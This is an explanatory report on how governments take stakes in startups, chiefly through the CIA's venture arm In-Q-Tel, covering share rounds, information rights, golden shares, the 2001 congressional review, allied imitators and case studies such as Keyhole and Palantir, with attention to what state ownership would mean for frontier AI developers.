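# State venture funding of frontier AI startups: effects on security, oversight and trust

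## What does a government get when it buys part of a company?

One way a government can put public money into a private company is to buy shares, which are units of ownership. A share gives its holder a claim on part of the company's profits, part of the proceeds if someone buys the company, and usually a vote. Some governments buy shares through a state venture arm, a government-financed fund that takes small holdings in young companies to serve a public purpose such as intelligence or defence. The best known is In-Q-Tel, which the CIA set up in 1999. Governments also buy shares directly, on a far larger scale. The American total is $27 billion, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

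When a government buys part of a company, what the government can learn and change depends mostly on the contract that comes with the shares, and less on the size of its stake.

### Rounds, valuations and percentages

A young company raises money in rounds. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), describes a round as a period in which a company raises money from investors on the same or similar terms. A seed round usually comes first, then Series A, Series B and so on, and the share price generally rises each time. In the lettered rounds, investors typically receive preferred stock, whose owners get paid before ordinary shareholders if somebody buys the company.

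In a priced round the company and its investors agree on a valuation, which is a price for the whole company. It is a bargain more than a measurement. Carta's *Pre-money vs. post-money valuations* describes the figure as an expression of how much investors will pay for a certain percentage of ownership. The pre-money valuation is the price before the new money arrives, and adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. The investor's share follows from that:

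investor's share = money invested ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose a company that makes translation software has 9 million shares and agrees with a state fund on a price of $2 each. Its pre-money valuation is $18 million. The fund pays $2 million for 1 million new shares, which brings the post-money valuation to $20 million and gives the fund 10 per cent of the company. A year later, private investors put in $20 million at a pre-money valuation of $60 million. The post-money valuation is $80 million, so they get 25 per cent. The fund still has its 1 million shares, but they are now only 7.5 per cent of the company, a reduction that investors call dilution. The holding is worth $6 million, three times what the fund paid, but carries a smaller share of the vote. To stay at 10 per cent, the fund would have had to spend another $2 million in the second round.

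Press reports often don't say whether a company's valuation includes the new investment, which affects how large a share the investor gets. In the SEC's example, $250,000 invested "at a $1 million valuation" buys 20 per cent of a company if the $1 million excludes the new money and 25 per cent if it includes it.

### What the holder can see and stop

All the holdings in the example are minority stakes, too small to control a company by votes alone. A 10 per cent stake brings a proportional claim on profits and assets, as CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains, though most real deals are more complicated. Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, the definition that US officials apply when they review foreign investment, control can also come from a dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share or a contract. The US Department of Defense is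 the largest shareholder in the rare-earth miner MP Materials with only 15 per cent.

Information rights are contractual rights to receive company data that outsiders do not see. Many American deals start from a template published by the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body. Its *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) gives larger investors annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within 45 days, and the approved budget. These investors may also visit the premises, examine the books and question the officers. The company can withhold from inspection anything it reasonably considers a trade secret, and all these rights lapse when the company lists on a stock exchange.

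Two of the template's less prominent clauses directly affect governments. The first lets an investor use confidential information only to monitor its investment or make decisions about it, with exceptions such as disclosure that a law or court requires. A ministry that learned of a dangerous product from company papers would therefore probably breach the standard wording if it passed them to a regulator without being asked. The second, which is optional, denies accounts and inspections to certain buyers who come in through an existing investor if a freedom-of-information law might force them to disclose what they receive, as it might with many public bodies.

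Information rights give an investor little insight into how a company's technology works. They cover mainly financial data and a list of who owns how much of the company, according to *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An investor who wants technical plans has to negotiate for them separately.

A board observer may attend board meetings and read board papers but cannot vote or block decisions. The observer hears about a planned product, a lawsuit or a possible sale of the company while the directors are still discussing it. The company may send the observer out of the room to protect trade secrets or legal advice.

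US rules on foreign investment give some idea of how valuable a board seat is. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. Under a rule that FindLaw reproduces, a foreign stake in certain sensitive US businesses counts as a "covered investment", even without control, if it brings access to non-public technical information, a seat on the board as member or observer, or a role in important decisions other than by voting shares. Because the rule includes observers, American officials evidently think that even someone who only listens at board meetings can learn information worth protecting.

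A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price the parties fix now. The right lasts for a set time, according to *Warrant*, a glossary entry from the law firm Orrick. If the state fund in the example had also held a warrant for 100,000 shares at $2, it could have paid $200,000 after the second round for shares worth $600,000. A warrant brings no dividends or votes until the holder uses it, as AccountingTools' *Warrant definition* points out. Until then, it also gives the holder no access to company information and no power to block decisions.

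A work programme is a paid agreement under which a backed company adapts its product to a government user's needs. It is separate from ownership, but the state may well learn more from it than from holding shares, because government users try the product and send it back to the engineers with complaints. An In-Q-Tel job advertisement describes a manager who handles eight to twelve of these programmes at once, transfers the results to intelligence agencies and looks for further users there. The agency can shape the version it pays for but has no veto over what the company sells to everyone else.

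A golden share is a special share that gives its holder a veto or a board right out of proportion to its size. The device spread in the 1980s, when the British government sold off utilities and defence companies and often kept one such share, as ECGI's *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* recounts. Golden shares in Britain's water and electricity companies capped any one holder's votes at 15 per cent, and when they expired, buyers took over all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies within two years. The European Court of Justice ruled on golden shares 18 times between 2000 and 2013 and upheld only two arrangements.

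The United States obtained its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The share pays the government nothing, but it lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions, including plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad. According to a Harvard Law Review commentary, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the government first used the veto after the company announced in September 2025 that it would close an Illinois steelworks with 800 workers, and the company complied. The commentary is favorable to the tool but also cites the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who considers the government's means of enforcing it relatively weak. The Illinois case does not settle whether she is right, because U.S. Steel chose not to fight the veto.

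### Shares beside grants, loans and contracts

A government does not have to own part of a company to get something from it. The usual alternatives to ownership differ in what the state can learn, influence and earn.

| Instrument | What the state can learn | What it can influence | What it can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | How the company spends the grant and whether it meets its milestones | The funded project, through conditions | No money back, as a rule |
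| Loan | Whether the company can repay | The company's finances, through the loan's terms | Interest, at most |
| Purchase contract | How the product performs, often in technical detail | The version that government users receive | The product itself |
| Minority stake | Accounts and budgets, sometimes board papers | Votes in proportion to the holding, more under special terms | A part of any growth in value, without a ceiling |

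Under a purchase contract, the buyer learns much more about the product than about the company that makes it. The buyer can set specifications, demand tests and refuse delivery, but normally has no right to know whether the supplier will soon run out of cash or who is about to acquire it.

A state that lends $10 million gets back at most the $10 million plus interest, and it can lose the whole sum. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* gives this asymmetry as the justification for the warrants that Congress attached to the rescue loan for the carmaker Chrysler in 1980. The practice has returned. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*, many of Washington's recent equity investments are in fact warrants on top of ordinary loans, and the government gains a say in a company's business in exchange for its help.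 A state that holds only warrants has no votes yet, so its say has to come from the terms of the loan or from the company's wish to stay on good terms with a powerful lender.

A shareholding does not always give a government more formal influence. Fortune observes that grants carry conditions that the recent American shareholdings lack. When Washington turned a grant to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9 per cent stake, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. CSIS still sees room for pressure behind the scenes. It also points out that the government that owns part of one company decides on export controls for the whole industry. This is the owner-regulator conflict, in which a government profits from a company whose conduct it must police. Ownership makes this problem much worse than a grant or a purchase does, because the government gains when the company's shares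 rise. A government that is only a customer may still go easy on a supplier it depends on.

### Three kinds of state investor

A government asks for different sets of these rights depending on what it wants from the deal. Intelligence and defence venture arms want technology. *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* (Smith, 2014), a lawyer's presentation to the US National Academies, describes In-Q-Tel as a strategic investor that delivers solutions and is "not a Venture Capital firm". AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, likewise reports that In-Q-Tel's first concern is whether a product solves a CIA problem. Commercial success matters too, because a company that fails leaves the agency with a product that nobody maintains.

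Other public funds want growth or national capacity. They hope companies will expand at home, hire people and attract private money, and they have little need to redesign a product for a government user. Their aims are close to a private investor's. British Business Bank's *5 benefits of equity finance for growing businesses*, a guide from the UK's state development bank, contrasts a lender, who cares about a company's success only until the company repays its loan, with a shareholder, who wants as much growth as possible. The guide refers to minority shares of 10 to 30 per cent.

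Treasuries and wealth funds want returns or strategic control, and a stake can provide one without the other. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that in July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 per cent of their shares. A plain 5 per cent holding would bring the public money with hardly any control, unlike the U.S. Steel golden share, which brings control but no money. A ministry's name doesn't reliably show what kind of investor it is. The Pentagon's stake in MP Materials serves to secure a supply of rare earths, so in that deal a defence department is acting like a treasury seeking strategic control.

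Most of the historical record concerns the venture arms, whereas the boldest proposals for AI companies come from the world of treasuries and wealth funds. Evidence about one is a poor guide to the other, partly because the scale is so different. A slide deck by In-Q-Tel (2024) gives its usual investment as $250,000 to $500,000 for shares alone, and up to $3 million with a work programme. An investment of $500,000 buys 2.5 per cent of a company worth $20 million and pays a few engineers for a year, but it buys only 0.0005 per cent of a company worth $100 billion, whose managers would hardly notice it. If small companies adapted their products for the agencies because they needed the cash or a first big customer, a large AI developer has much less reason to do so.

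The record of venture arms is also hard to interpret because they pick companies whose technology already suits their agencies. A company that later sells mostly to governments may do so because the investor chose well rather than because it influenced the company. A treasury that holds 5 per cent of a very valuable company has a financial reason to dislike rules that would lower the share price, and it belongs to the same government that writes them. A small venture arm has little money at stake and no such rules to write, so its history could exaggerate how much state investment shapes products and offer almost no evidence about whether it weakens regulation. Evidence about contracts is easier to apply to larger companies, because a confidentiality clause or a board observer's seat works in much the same way in a company of thirty people as in one of five thousand.

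### AI developers and the questions they raise

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds or aims to build AI systems at or near the limit of current ability. States care about these companies partly because their systems are dual-use, with both civilian and military or intelligence uses. For example, a model that helps programmers fix software flaws can also help attackers find them. Bloomberg Government's *Private Sector Investment Heats Up at US Agencies* (2026) describes a Pentagon that wants the newest technology as fast as possible and agencies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on loans, shares and warrants to get it. States also care because of the money involved. Major US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and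 Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), which treats government stakes as one possible answer to the question of who will share in the wealth that AI creates. These companies also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which are unusually easy to steal for their value and let anyone who copies them run the model.

The history of earlier state-backed companies can help explain three effects of state investment. The first is access, meaning who in government could see and use a company's technology, and on what terms. The second is secrecy, which covers both hidden investments and hidden work. The third is dual-use drift, a gradual shift of a company's products, staff or revenue from civilian to security work, or the reverse. For AI developers, the corresponding concerns are transparency, safety governance and international trust. Transparency concerns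 how much the public could still find out about a partly state-owned company. Safety governance concerns whether that state would test the company's models and enforce rules even if doing so hurt its own investment. International trust concerns whether a hospital or ministry abroad would use a model when another country's government attends the developer's board meetings.

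## How does In-Q-Tel choose, fund and steer companies?

In-Q-Tel influences companies mostly by paying them to adapt a product and by finding government users who will try it, and less by owning shares. By March 2001, two years after its founding, In-Q-Tel had spent about $30.1 million on programmes, prototypes and pilots and $2.6 million on shares. These figures come from *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), Business Executives for National Security's report on a review that Congress ordered.

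### Why the CIA went outside the government

In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA developed some of the most advanced technology of its time, including the U-2 spy plane. By 1998 its officials saw that private companies had overtaken it in information technology. Ruth David, who had joined the agency from a national laboratory in 1995, did not have internet access at her desk, according to the Homeland Security Institute's *Venture Capital Concept Analysis* (2005). When she asked start-ups and investors in California for help, some told her the CIA was too small a customer to bother with.

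In May 1998 the CIA's director, George Tenet, announced that the agency would create an outside nonprofit enterprise to bring in new technology. A working group of senior officials then studied how the government already obtained technology. The group rejected the purely governmental models, mainly because it doubted that any could keep pace with the commercial market.

The CIA rejected federally funded research centres, nonprofit organisations that do technical work for a government sponsor, as too bureaucratic. Molzahn (2003), in *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model*, adds that these centres usually hire their own engineers and rarely work with unconventional commercial firms. The CIA also rejected DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, because DARPA looks for technology ahead of anything that exists, whereas the CIA wanted good commercial products it could get working on its own systems.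 Ordinary government purchasing was also unsuitable because its rules and paperwork kept many small companies away.

In-Q-Tel soon ran into that last problem. It first hired an experienced intelligence contractor to combine existing products, but the results were disappointing. It then invited companies to bid on specific requirements, but many start-ups were not interested, and SAIC, a large and long-standing CIA contractor, won two of the projects. In September 1999 Gilman Louie, a developer of computer games, became chief executive, and newspapers described In-Q-Tel as the CIA's venture capital firm. More than 250 small companies promptly sent in ideas. In-Q-Tel, the best-known state venture arm, thus began as an experiment in purchasing and only later started to obtain shares in the companies it was paying.

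### A nonprofit outside the agency

A group of private citizens led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, founded In-Q-Tel in Delaware in February 1999 at the CIA's request. It is a nonprofit corporation without shares, so nobody owns it. A board of trustees governs it, and if it closes, its assets go to the US government. The rules in force in 2001 split any net investment proceeds equally between further In-Q-Tel projects and technology that the CIA chose.

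A charter and a contract bind In-Q-Tel to the CIA. The charter, which both sides signed in July 1999 for a five-year term, sets out the purpose of the relationship. Under the contract, the CIA gives In-Q-Tel new funding and a new list of problems to work on each year. A 1949 law gives the CIA unusual freedom in how it spends its budget, and the agency used that freedom to waive some normal purchasing rules.

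A CIA liaison office called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center manages the contract. In 2001 it had 13 employees, who wrote unclassified descriptions of the agency's classified needs and looked for people in the agency who might use the resulting products. In-Q-Tel depended on them heavily because, by design, only a handful of its own employees had security clearances.

The CIA has no formal veto over share purchases. According to the Homeland Security Institute, the agency's liaison office observes In-Q-Tel's investment review board and receives notice of each purchase, and if the office objects, the trustees review the deal again. But the agency writes the problem list and sets In-Q-Tel's funding each year. A company with one client is unlikely to make many investments that the client dislikes, so In-Q-Tel's early independence probably gave it more freedom over how it made deals than over their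 purpose.

### One deal, from problem to purchase

A deal starts with a problem the CIA wants solved. To draw up the first list of problems in 1999, the liaison office asked the CIA's 80 or more offices what they needed, interviewed about 100 specialists and collected some 500 suggestions. It merged similar requests and removed those it could not describe without revealing secrets, which left 30 to 40 problems to be narrowed down further. The final entries were broad and included flexible search, resistance to hacking and a way to browse the internet unobserved.

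In-Q-Tel's staff then search the market, looking into around 1,000 companies a year, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). Steve Bowsher, now the chief executive, trained associates to comb newspapers, blogs and newsletters for promising companies and call them, because he feared that the best ones might never send in a business plan. The staff also write up companies that In-Q-Tel does not invest in, so the intelligence agencies can learn about a start-up's work without owning a stake in the company. One CIA official told Bowsher that he valued these briefings because new technology no longer surprised him.

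Next, before In-Q-Tel buys any shares, engineers vet the company. In-Q-Tel used to examine the business first, but by 2001 it was changing the order, since a healthy company with the wrong technology was no use to the CIA. The head of one backed company told an Air Force researcher in 2004 that people with doctorates sat in his office for two or three months and asked questions that no commercial customer had asked. In-Q-Tel also examines the company's accounts and security, according to Rubinson's slides for potential partners, *IQT Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology* (2026).

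If the company passes, In-Q-Tel usually invests alongside private funds. In 2001, a purchase above $250,000 needed approval from the trustees or their finance committee. Part of In-Q-Tel employees' pay goes into a fund that invests in the same companies. This gives them a personal financial reason to prefer companies that will grow, even though In-Q-Tel's main purpose is to supply technology.

In-Q-Tel has said that commercial investors usually put in around $40 for every dollar of its own, up from $2.15 in 2001. This ratio is weak evidence of how much private money In-Q-Tel attracts. In 2001 it was more likely to invest in companies that other venture funds had already backed, and some of that $40 would surely have been invested anyway. Still, a private investor who cannot judge a technology may well value In-Q-Tel's approval. Paul Kwan of the venture fund General Catalyst, which has followed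 In-Q-Tel into several companies, told German that the vetting was painful but worth it.

In-Q-Tel combines its investment with a work programme, which it now calls a technology development agreement. In 2001 every share purchase came with a work programme, although only about half of all deals included shares. The company might deliver a feasibility study, a prototype or a version of its product that meets the CIA's needs. Engineers on the project cannot normally access the agency's secret systems, so In-Q-Tel tests the product on unclassified imitations with similar kinds and amounts of data. It also wants the product to sell to civilians, which spreads the cost. If the work goes badly, In-Q-Tel can stop paying. In one early case it ended a project and saved two-thirds of the contract's value.

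The hardest bargaining in the early years was over intellectual property. The charter required In-Q-Tel to obtain rights for the whole government to use the technology In-Q-Tel funded, but software companies resisted, so In-Q-Tel and the CIA added a narrower licence for the CIA alone. In nine cases the CIA gave up patent rights because In-Q-Tel could not close the deal otherwise. A large AI developer could probably win more concessions because it needs the money less.

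After the prototype stage, a government office runs a pilot, trying the product in its own work. Altaeros, an In-Q-Tel portfolio company, had built an uncrewed blimp that carries a communications antenna. An agency that Altaeros cannot name was spending millions of dollars on a less capable system and sent observers to a demonstration flight. The blimp tore apart in front of them. The agency stayed interested and suggested that Altaeros buy stronger fabric from a US military supplier, and the next version worked. The agency changed the product by giving technical advice as a likely buyer, without needing a shareholder's vote.

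A successful pilot does not guarantee a sale, because the CIA has to issue a separate purchase contract. Officially, it gives products from In-Q-Tel no preference over competitors. But it may buy without a competition if there is only one suitable supplier or if it already holds a licence. In 2005 Louie said that about half of the roughly 100 technologies from In-Q-Tel's companies were in use, 40 per cent were still in development and 10 per cent had failed.

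The Homeland Security Institute repeated Louie's numbers without auditing them, and it was close to its subject. Ruth David headed the company that managed the institute. Thomas J. Benjamin, who led the institute's study, has the same name as the director of the CIA's liaison office in 2001.

### What the contract gives In-Q-Tel

Rubinson's slides describe In-Q-Tel as a non-controlling investor alongside venture funds. It can fund a company through shares, debt, warrants or a work programme, and it asks for a board observer or information rights. The usual share purchase is no larger than the figure In-Q-Tel reported in 2024, but the upper limit for a work programme has risen from $3 million to $5 million.

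The terms are flexible partly because companies object to different things. For example, a company that refuses to let other agencies use its software might offer In-Q-Tel warrants instead. When In-Q-Tel chose investments in 2001, it considered whether it could get a seat on the company's board. The terms in the 2026 slides give it a board observer instead of a director, which is less formal power than it once hoped for, and no veto over a company's products, customers or sale.

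Access to information may matter more than votes. In-Q-Tel holds the rights, not the CIA, but in 2005 the CIA's liaison office had complete access to the details of In-Q-Tel's deals, so a company that negotiated with In-Q-Tel had to assume that the CIA would learn the terms. The CIA did not necessarily see the company's later board papers, since that would depend on the confidentiality clauses in each contract.

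### The review that Congress ordered

Congress called In-Q-Tel an experiment and told the CIA to arrange an independent study of its costs and benefits. The CIA chose Business Executives for National Security, a nonprofit association of business leaders, which assembled a 30-person panel chaired by C. Lawrence Meador, a technology entrepreneur. Most members came from venture capital, banking, law and technology, and several had served in the military or in intelligence. The panel worked from January to June 2001, and the study included more than 100 interviews.

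Several panelists were sceptical at first, asking why taxpayers should fund a competitor to private investors and whether this was legal, but they came to support In-Q-Tel. By then it had looked at over 750 business plans, contracted with 23 companies and started three pilots, which the panel considered impressive for a two-year-old venture. One early product was an electronic briefing tool that the CIA used for George W. Bush before he took office. The CIA reviewed the panel's report for legal and security reasons before its release, but the report is still unflattering to the agency.

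Its main complaint was that the CIA was a poor customer. Software for the agency's secret network had to go through up to six review boards and 136 steps. CIA analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from their own managers, and some offices resented it as a tax because the money had come out of their budgets. In at least one case, In-Q-Tel had to do much of the installation work because the office that wanted the product lacked the technical staff. According to Route Fifty's *Give In-Q-Tel more time, review panel says*, the criticism was that the CIA had not stated its needs clearly and had no clear plan for using what In-Q-Tel produced.

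The panel praised the problem list as apparently the CIA's first attempt to set out its technology needs across the whole agency. But the CIA had no clear technology strategy behind the list, and some of the people who were supposed to benefit said the entries were so broad that almost any product could fit. In-Q-Tel sometimes invested before anyone had found a user, and in one such case the eventual user did not want the product. Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel also could not agree on how to measure success. Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* reports that they had already tried two sets of measures.

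The CIA responded by involving users earlier and by paying for pilots from a separate fund, so that an office could test a product without spending its own budget. Molzahn counted seven active pilots soon afterwards. The panel had also advised that In-Q-Tel should serve only the CIA until it had proved itself there, but according to In-Q-Tel's timeline, its partnership with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, dates from 2001, the year of the review.

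### Growth and the change of strategy in 2026

In-Q-Tel is now much larger, although its individual deals are not.

| | Early years | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or investments | 23 companies under contract (June 2001) | More than 850 investments (April 2026) |
| Staff | 35 (2001) | About 180 (May 2026) |
| Public money per year | $33 million (fiscal year 2001) | Around $100 million (July 2025) |
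| Money per company | Up to $5 million in total (2002) | $250,000 to $500,000 in shares, and up to $5 million for a work programme (2026) |

About 15 per cent of In-Q-Tel's investments are in companies outside the United States, including 30 in Britain and 14 in Germany. Sven Kruck of the German drone maker Quantum Systems credits American investors, including In-Q-Tel, with helping it win work from the CIA and the FBI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*. In-Q-Tel's government partners have also grown from the CIA alone to some twenty organisations, including the FBI, the National Security Agency, the US Army and Navy and, since 2018, the Australian and British intelligence communities.

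In-Q-Tel had roughly $1 billion in assets in 2025, and German, using its tax filings, estimates that it has invested at least $1.8 billion since 1999. The 2001 panel predicted that a big success would weaken the CIA's financial hold on In-Q-Tel and leave the agency to rely on the contract and the trustees. In-Q-Tel's assets now equal about ten years of public funding, so it may be approaching that point, unless much of the sum is in shares it cannot easily sell.

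In May 2026 Bowsher announced that In-Q-Tel would make fewer, larger investments. They will focus on autonomy (machines such as drones that operate with little human control), critical infrastructure, and contested logistics (keeping troops supplied while an enemy tries to prevent it). Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* reports that he first consulted defence, intelligence and homeland security officials, and that about a dozen employees left or lost their jobs in the process. Bowsher expects the government to move much of its spending from a few expensive weapons to many cheap unmanned ones.

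Rubinson's slides, from shortly before the announcement, describe the same change as a move from picking technologies or investments to starting from a mission's needs. They also suggest that the larger bets will go into work programmes, because the ceiling for those has risen by two-thirds since 2024 while the range for share purchases has not changed. If that pattern continues, In-Q-Tel will have more say over what its companies build without owning much more of them. The new ceiling is a smaller change than it looks, since In-Q-Tel was already prepared to commit $5 million to a single company in 2002, when the money bought more.

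In October 2026 the Pentagon announced an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel covering six fields, including applied AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons. According to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026), In-Q-Tel will search for companies and check their technology, and the Pentagon will find military sponsors for the products that pass. The partners aim to get prototypes to battlefield evaluations within 12 months. The Pentagon also gets organised access to In-Q-Tel's portfolio of young companies, so other agencies may now look at the work of a start-up that accepted money with one agency in mind.

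### The imitators

Other American agencies began copying In-Q-Tel almost immediately. *Assessing National Security Venture Capitalist Initiatives* (2004), a set of slides from the National Defense University, compares five such programmes with budgets between $1 million and $35 million a year, and describes the evidence of their impact as largely anecdotal. Some did not buy shares. The Navy, for example, took venture capitalists aboard aircraft carriers to show them what sailors needed, then bought promising products in the normal way.

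The closest copy of In-Q-Tel was the US Army's OnPoint. In July 2001, the Army's scientific advisers concluded that an Army version of In-Q-Tel was not the right solution, but Congress set aside $25 million for one anyway. The law required a nonprofit, so the Army used a new one, OnPoint Technologies, which had a for-profit company, MILCOM, manage its investments. The Army could recommend two of OnPoint's five trustees. MILCOM had an incentive both to get the Army to adopt products and to sell shares at a profit. According to an Army planning slide, a for-profit manager would increase the tension between those goals. OnPoint did not offer companies Army business, which Army officials saw as the biggest difference from In-Q-Tel.

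By 2005 OnPoint had received $40 million and held stakes in eight companies, and it worked mostly on portable power for soldiers. One of the companies made a $5 gauge that shows how much charge is left in an $80 battery, so soldiers need not throw away batteries that still work. Army auditors reportedly credited the gauge with saving $75 million, nearly twice the fund's total budget. These savings did not depend on the value of OnPoint's shares.

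Allied governments have built funds with quite different terms.

| Fund | Who is behind it | What a company receives | What the fund receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel | The CIA and other agencies, through a nonprofit | A small share purchase and a paid work programme | A minority stake, information or a board observer, and an adapted product |
| OnPoint | The US Army, through a nonprofit with a for-profit manager | A share purchase, with no promise of Army business | Shares |
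| National Security Strategic Investment Fund | The British government and the British Business Bank | A share purchase, made directly or through private funds | Shares, and early knowledge of dual-use technology |
| Libertad | Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service | Research money, up to 2 million shekels per project | A non-exclusive licence to use the technology, and no shares |
| NATO Innovation Fund | 24 NATO governments | A share purchase from a €1 billion fund | Shares |

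The British fund, which dates from 2018, works more like an ordinary investor than In-Q-Tel does. It invests on commercial terms, and a development bank helps to run it, so financial return carries more weight. The NATO fund is owned by many governments, but not the United States, and professional managers choose its companies. Any one of those governments would find it hard to use the fund to make a company serve its own purposes.

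Libertad, which Mossad launched in 2017, pays for companies' research in return for the right to use the result. It takes no equity, although it is often called an investment fund. The company keeps its intellectual property and can sell the product to others, while Mossad has no shareholder's vote and earns nothing if the company's value rises. A licence like this is enough for an intelligence service that only wants to use a technology, and it avoids the conflict of interest that arises when the state both owns part of a company and regulates it.

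## How does intelligence backing change a company's products and customers?

In-Q-Tel's backing has usually added government business to a small company's existing business without changing its core product. Intelligence agencies see the product early and can ask for changes, and the company meets users it could not have found by itself. It is much less certain how far In-Q-Tel caused its successful companies to do well, because it chooses companies whose technology the agencies already want. The best causal evidence comes from other programmes, mainly US Air Force research awards and Chinese police contracts.

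### What backed companies said in 2004

*Government Venture Capital* (Belko, 2004), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, gives a detailed account from the companies' side. Michael Belko, an Air Force captain, wrote to all 21 companies that In-Q-Tel publicly listed as investments. Six never replied, one refused, and he discarded one interview because the person's job gave no strategic view of the company, which left 13 interviews. The interviewees included founders, chief scientists and heads of marketing as well as chief executives. He interviewed them by phone between November 2003 and January 2004, for 25 minutes to an hour each.

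Belko acknowledges that because In-Q-Tel supplied his interview contacts, managers who hoped for a second investment had a reason to speak favorably of the firm, even with a promise of anonymity. His sample also leaves out eight companies whose link to In-Q-Tel was not public and three that had gone out of business, and the CIA declined to take part. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the arrangement worked for surviving companies than of how often it succeeded.

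Six of the 13 companies already had government contracts when In-Q-Tel invested. Four had never seriously pursued government customers, mostly because they expected slow bureaucracy or had nobody who knew how to sell to an agency. After working with In-Q-Tel, all 13 intended to seek more government work, and 12 said their prospects had improved at least somewhat.

Ten companies valued In-Q-Tel's introductions and publicity, nine its endorsement of their technology and nine its money. Only four mentioned help with product development. One company, which later raised $11 million elsewhere, said it would have accepted as little as $75,000 from In-Q-Tel just to have the relationship. Another had a product so ambitious that customers would not spend time testing it until In-Q-Tel vouched for it. Bill Anderson, the founder of a company that protects computer screens from onlookers, told Coster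 (2013), in *Venture capitalism for spy games*, that the investment made potential government clients more comfortable.

The interviews show that the introductions could work quickly. In-Q-Tel found one software company through magazine articles while looking for a solution to a particular problem inside the CIA. Within a week of an online demonstration, people from the agency flew to the company's office. The company had never had a government customer and hadn't known how to approach one. By late 2003 it had several contracts with intelligence agencies.

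Product changes were mostly modest. A manager at one company said that In-Q-Tel had not altered the product's architecture or direction, but had changed the order in which engineers built some features. In-Q-Tel had also asked for a few things that no other customer was likely to want. Meeting its demands for testing and documentation made a young company more disciplined. Another company insisted on putting anything it built with In-Q-Tel's money into the standard product for all its customers. A company that hoped to sell to both intelligence agencies and oil companies prioritized features that both could use.

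Sales changed more than engineering. The software company that In-Q-Tel found through magazine articles kept the same core technology but wrote a separate pitch for intelligence agencies, because its commercial pitch did not describe their problem. Another company, far from Washington, had thought the government market was out of reach. It was within weeks of closing when In-Q-Tel contacted it again after a year's silence. It survived and, by the time of the interview, had a separate group for government systems.

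The arrangement also had drawbacks. One executive complained that In-Q-Tel sometimes separated the company from its software's future users, making it harder to learn what they needed. Another had signed a licence covering the whole CIA, so the company could earn nothing more there from the same product, however many analysts used it. A company in that position has to find other customers, in other agencies or the commercial market.

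### How to measure a shift between civilian and security work

Interviews of this kind can't show how far a company moved. A simple measure of dual-use drift is the change in the share of revenue that comes from military and intelligence customers:

drift = later security share of revenue − security share at the time of the investment

A positive number means the company has moved toward security work. Suppose agencies provide $1 million of a company's $2 million in revenue when a state fund invests, and $5 million of its $50 million five years later. The agencies now buy five times as much, but their share of revenue has fallen from 50 to 10 per cent, so the company has drifted 40 points toward civilian work.

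Revenue is a poor guide to a company that has hardly sold anything yet, so it helps to count how many new features serve only security users and how many employees hold security clearances. Different measures can conflict. The company that was courting oil firms planned to sell to a civilian industry, but its staffing was moving it toward the intelligence agencies. Several employees had clearances, and the executive whom Belko interviewed was waiting for a polygraph test.

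### Keyhole, Palantir and companies that turned to the military

Keyhole, a mapping company, moved toward civilian use. It wanted to build a tool for the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the Pentagon body that analysed maps and satellite pictures. In-Q-Tel invested in 2003, and German reports In-Q-Tel's claim that within weeks the agency was using Keyhole's technology to support American troops in Iraq. Google then bought Keyhole and in 2005 released a new commercial version, Google Earth.

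The first step took only a few weeks, which is too short to redesign mapping software and suggests that In-Q-Tel had found a nearly finished product. The agency benefited from early access but did not keep the technology to itself. Google, which already had a huge civilian audience, bought Keyhole and took the product to the public. In-Q-Tel may have helped make Keyhole a company that Google wanted to buy, but this one case is not enough to tell whether Google would have bought it anyway.

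Palantir is harder to classify. Its software combines large amounts of scattered data, such as phone records and financial transactions, so that users can find patterns. Coster reports that former PayPal employees, including Peter Thiel, developed it from software that PayPal had used to detect fraud. In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million early on, within what Coster gives as its usual range of $1 million to $3 million. By 2013 Palantir had raised more than $300 million in venture funding, so In-Q-Tel had supplied less than 1 per cent of it.

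In-Q-Tel's help in reaching users probably mattered more than its investment. Palantir's engineers repeatedly tested the software with CIA analysts and revised it based on their feedback. A start-up could hardly have arranged these trials on its own, and they gave the CIA influence over the product that In-Q-Tel's small stake alone would never have brought.

According to Palantir's accounts, government customers provided 47 per cent of its revenue in 2019 and 55 per cent in 2024, with commercial customers providing the rest. Some of those government customers are civilian bodies such as health agencies. Palantir has moved toward civilian work since its early years, when it was building a product for intelligence analysts, but toward security work if the starting point is PayPal's fraud software. The company had become far too large for its first state investor to explain much of the recent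 change. German reports that investors valued it at $250 billion in 2025, on revenue of less than $3 billion the year before.

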